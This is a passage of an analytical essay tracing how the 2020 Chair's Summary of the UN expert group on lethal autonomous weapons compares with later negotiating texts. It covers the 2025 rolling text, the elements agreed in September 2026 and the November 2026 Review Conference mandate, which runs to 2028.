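It is much harder to imagine a consensus report containing the more striking parts of the 2020 Summary. The United States had already objected to the term "human control", and Russia considered such notions subjective and easy to politicise, according to *Resume CCW GGE LAWS 2019 I* (2019), an account of that year's talks. Russia does not appear to have softened its position in 2020. Its written commentary that year, in the informal translation quoted by Just Security, credits highly autonomous weapons with neutralising risks that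 come from an operator's state of mind, including "ethical, religious or moral attitudes". Because Russia saw human involvement partly as a source of error, it would have had little reason to accept Gjorgjinski's "widely held view" that IHL requires it.

The American delegation was more hopeful, arguing in September that a common understanding of existing IHL could help to resolve "diverging perspectives on whether new law or norms are needed". This is plausible up to a point, since part of the disagreement is about what the law already requires. But supporters of a treaty would have to begin with the work that its opponents prefer. Just Security called the two sides' positions "seemingly irreconcilable".

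More meetings in 2021 did not reconcile the states' positions. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, a few states, including India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, used the consensus rule that December to block progress towards regulation. The disruption of 2020 probably kept the expert group from agreeing on a modest report, but it is unlikely to have prevented an agreement on a treaty or on human control.

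### The uses of a chair's text

Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, a later chair, was more explicit about the limits of his authority. He submitted the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024), also a working paper, "under his sole authority", to capture his own understanding of the session and keep "an informal record of proceedings". He was describing the first reading of a draft that he had presented on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", whereas Gjorgjinski in 2019 was supplementing a report that states had just adopted.

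A chair's text can preserve points that negotiation tends to remove. In den Bosch could write that a majority found part of his description of LAWS broadly agreeable, and that one delegation saw no need for new binding rules. If the text had needed everyone's consent, either side could have insisted on softer wording. A chair's text can also keep useful phrases in circulation, as Gjorgjinski's sentences from 2019 show.

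The Chair's Summary cannot give its wording the standing of agreed language. According to in den Bosch, delegations that wanted wording to build on in 2024 pointed to the 2019 and 2023 reports, which states had adopted. A diplomat who quotes the 2020 Summary on an "emerging consensus" has evidence that an experienced chair thought he saw one, but any state can reply that it never agreed to the sentence. Russia can add that it does not recognise the meeting.

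## What became of the matters it recorded?

By the end of 2026, the CCW's members had agreed by consensus on versions of several points that Gjorgjinski had recorded on his own authority, including limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates. They had dropped or softened others, and had still not decided whether the result should be legally binding.

### From 2021 to 2023

Pecsteen, the new chair, began with informal consultations in June 2021. Elizabeth Minor had urged like-minded states to write joint papers, and several now did. Human Rights Watch cites two of these papers as examples of treaty proposals stronger and more specific than those of September 2020: one from Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay, and another from Brazil, Chile and Mexico.

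According to UNODA, the group reached no consensus on the content of Pecsteen's draft conclusions and recommendations during the year's formal sessions, and agreed only to annex them to its report. The Sixth Review Conference that December gave the group a new mandate to resume work in 2022, but did not open negotiations on a treaty.

A second document has the same title as the 2020 Summary and is easily confused with it. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes a "Chairperson's Summary" that covers both 2020 and 2021 and records the group's failure to agree a report for the Review Conference. This summary must therefore date from the end of 2021, and is presumably Pecsteen's. Its possible elements of consensus include a duty on states to ensure that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the setting in which a weapon operates. It also sets out four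 possible outcomes for the talks: a binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, or no further legal measures. All four were still possible five years later.

Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil chaired the next round after states approved his appointment by a written silence procedure (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In May 2023 the group agreed a short report in which it concluded, among other things, that states should, where necessary, limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. In the 2020 summary, Gjorgjinski had credited a similar idea only to "several delegations".

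Later in 2023 the High Contracting Parties instructed the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Instrument" was as vague as "normative and operational framework" had been in 2019, since it could mean a treaty or a voluntary code. But the group now had to produce provisions, which it could do without first settling whether they would be legally binding.

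### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, organised the work around a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The Dutch Foreign Ministry's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a speech he gave in 2025, lists the draft's five "boxes": a working characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025).

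The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus". In den Bosch issued another version in June 2026. The group adopted its final report on 4 September, after what the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) calls intense negotiations into the night.

Two accounts describe the substance of the final version. One is den Bosch's presentation to a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The other is a detailed article by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The last column below paraphrases the agreed wording from these accounts.

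| Matter | 2020 Summary | Rolling text, December 2025 | Agreed elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | A "widely held view" that IHL requires "human control, involvement or judgement" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" needed to ensure lawful use | Control and human judgement needed to ensure lawful use |
| Time and area | "Several delegations" saw value in limits | States should limit duration, area, types of targets and number of engagements | Appropriate limits on scale, types of targets, duration and area |
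| Predictability | A feature of human control and a condition of complying with IHL | No use if effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | No separate ban on unpredictable weapons; use and expected effects must be capable of being understood |
| Deactivation | A person can "deactivate or override" the weapon | Timely deactivation "and/or" automatic self-destruction or shutdown | Ability to stop or neutralise the weapon, as far as feasible |
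| Bias | May harm compliance with IHL; gender and racial bias named | Measures against unintended bias and automation bias | Measures against bias in data and AI models, and automation bias |
| Characterisation | States had no agreed definition | Can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Similar, but must be capable of causing death; excludes attacks where a person chooses the specific target and the timing |

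### Human control

The wording on human control changed in a way that both sides of the 2020 argument, including the United States, could accept. In the December text, states combined "judgement" with "control" and wrote that the two are "needed to ensure" compliance with the law. Governments that find a duty of control in existing law can accept this, as can those that see control as a useful means of obeying the law.

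The compromise left the meaning of control largely open. Reaching Critical Will reports that delegations were still debating "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025. Most of the measures that explain the phrase are things states "should" do. In paragraph 27, Gjorgjinski wrote that people must make the judgements needed to authorise force. The nearest provision in the December text is that a human should assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. A commander could make that assessment once, before launching a weapon that then attacks several targets.

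Gjorgjinski had also wanted operators to understand a system well enough to be confident in it during "a particular attack". The December text has states ensure, through testing and training, that people understand a weapon's limits "in their expected use" and its likely effects in different circumstances. This is easier to satisfy, because a crew can know how a weapon generally behaves in cities and still have little idea how it will behave in a specific attack on a specific street.

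Russia had treated notions of human control as subjective, but at the preparatory meeting in September 2026 its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, according to the United Nations transcript. He added that states should choose their own forms and methods of control, and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia had come closer to Gjorgjinski's "widely held view" without accepting any particular limit on its weapons.

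The December text has no category for the fully autonomous systems "beyond human control" that Gjorgjinski's "emerging consensus" opposed. It prohibits LAWS that are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL", but IHL already forbids their use, so the ban adds little. The ICRC made a similar complaint about the final version in a working paper that 日本時事新聞 summarises, arguing that the group could not agree on the substance of prohibitions and restrictions and merely confirmed general principles.

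### Limits, shutdown and predictability

Of the matters the summary recorded, limits on time and area were the best preserved. The December text goes further than the sentence in paragraph 30 by also covering types of targets and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. These limits are recommendations to states, not prohibitions, but any participating state could have blocked them and none did.

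The provision on deactivation was weakened more. Gjorgjinski's phrase was about a person who can stop or override a weapon while it is running. Because the December text says "and/or", a state could meet the recommendation with a munition that nobody can recall but that destroys itself after twenty minutes. Minor had warned against treating self-destruction as a principle of control in itself, and this wording comes close to doing so. The final version also has a qualification about feasibility, which would help states whose weapons operate without a communication link.

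Gjorgjinski returned to predictability in five places in the summary, and by December 2025 it was the basis of a prohibition on using LAWS whose effects states cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Nine months later, according to the ICRC, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not make it into the final document. The ICRC was probably referring to the December provision or something close to it. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that what remains is a requirement that LAWS be understandable, both in their use and in the effects to expect as conditions vary. He said this requirement underpins the measures to reduce risk.

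Austria complained at that meeting of "important paragraphs deleted" and of last-minute changes by a few delegations, which it did not name. Earlier in the year, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation behind Reaching Critical Will. In den Bosch, by contrast, called the outcome "a monumental result" and stressed that every delegation had made difficult concessions. Both descriptions can be right. The group had never before agreed on anything this detailed, but to do so it dropped some of the provisions that would have constrained weapons most.

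### Bias and characterisation

By December 2025, states had dropped Gjorgjinski's reference to gender and race from the wording on bias. They wrote instead of "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", and added automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The new wording covers more kinds of error and includes a request that states act on them, whereas Gjorgjinski's sentence only described the problem. But it no longer specifies which groups an army's data might misrepresent.

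States made their clearest progress on characterising LAWS, the subject on which the Netherlands had seen the least movement in 2020. Under the December text, a system counts as a LAWS even if a person sets its target parameters or uses it only to damage objects. The second point partly meets the objection of Germany and Ireland that lethality depends on how people use a weapon. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the final version, the weapon must be capable of causing death, and the characterisation excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing.

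That exclusion closely resembles the line the American delegation drew in September 2020, using an anti-tank missile as its example. The missile would now count as a LAWS only when sent to search for its own targets, so the same weapon can be a LAWS in one use and not in another. That makes sense for rules on use but would make it difficult to ban or count the weapons themselves.

### Did the Summary influence the later texts?

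These resemblances do not show that anyone worked from the 2020 Summary. The same governments attended throughout and repeated themselves, and much of the later wording has an obvious source elsewhere. In 2020 Ireland cited the joint paper by nine states, which called for "spatial and temporal limits" and for supervision to "prevent redefinition of the weapon system's mission without human validation". The December text contains both ideas, the second as a provision against systems that significantly change their mission parameters without human intervention. In den Bosch could have taken them from the nine states' paper, their later speeches or the 2023 report rather than from Gjorgjinski's Summary.

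In its 2019 report, the group agreed that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The December text contains that sentence, and the chair's summary from the end of 2021 contains almost the same one. Since the group had already agreed the wording, its reappearance in 2021 is weak evidence that chairs' texts shape negotiations.

The later mandates also favoured such agreed texts. In den Bosch was instructed to build on the group's "recommendations and conclusions", and the 2020 Summary contained neither because the group had adopted nothing that year. He described the rolling text as a synthesis that included the group's previous work, so he may well have consulted the Summary, but the December text has no footnotes or references to earlier papers that could show whether he did.

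Within four months, Human Rights Watch had made substantial use of the Summary outside the negotiations. The organisation cited it in at least ten notes of its August 2021 report and arranged Gjorgjinski's phrases under the parts of the treaty it wanted: a general obligation, prohibitions and positive obligations. He had not organised them that way. For example, the report used his remark on setting boundaries to support treaty obligations, although a state could value such boundaries as good military practice and still oppose a treaty.

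### The decision of November 2026

The September report left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Governments arrived with incompatible plans. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations a year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

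The conference endorsed the September elements and gave the group until 2028 to turn them into a document, again "without prejudging its nature". According to 日本時事新聞, which had the adopted text, the decision avoids the word "negotiate". The group is to set out which IHL principles and requirements apply to LAWS and how to implement them, and to consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will then recommend a legal form for the document, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed, and must agree its report by consensus.

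Some headlines made the outcome sound firmer than this. *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story in Chronicle.lu, gives 2028 as the target for regulation, but under the mandate it is the deadline for a report. Any participating state can still prevent that report from recommending a treaty, and some have already opposed negotiations. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five against.

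Procedure was again a problem six years after the quarrel over video links, and the conference failed to adopt its agenda or rules of procedure. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports a diplomat's complaint that military powers had imposed many obstacles. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and again urged a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The group's next session is due to open on 1 March 2027.
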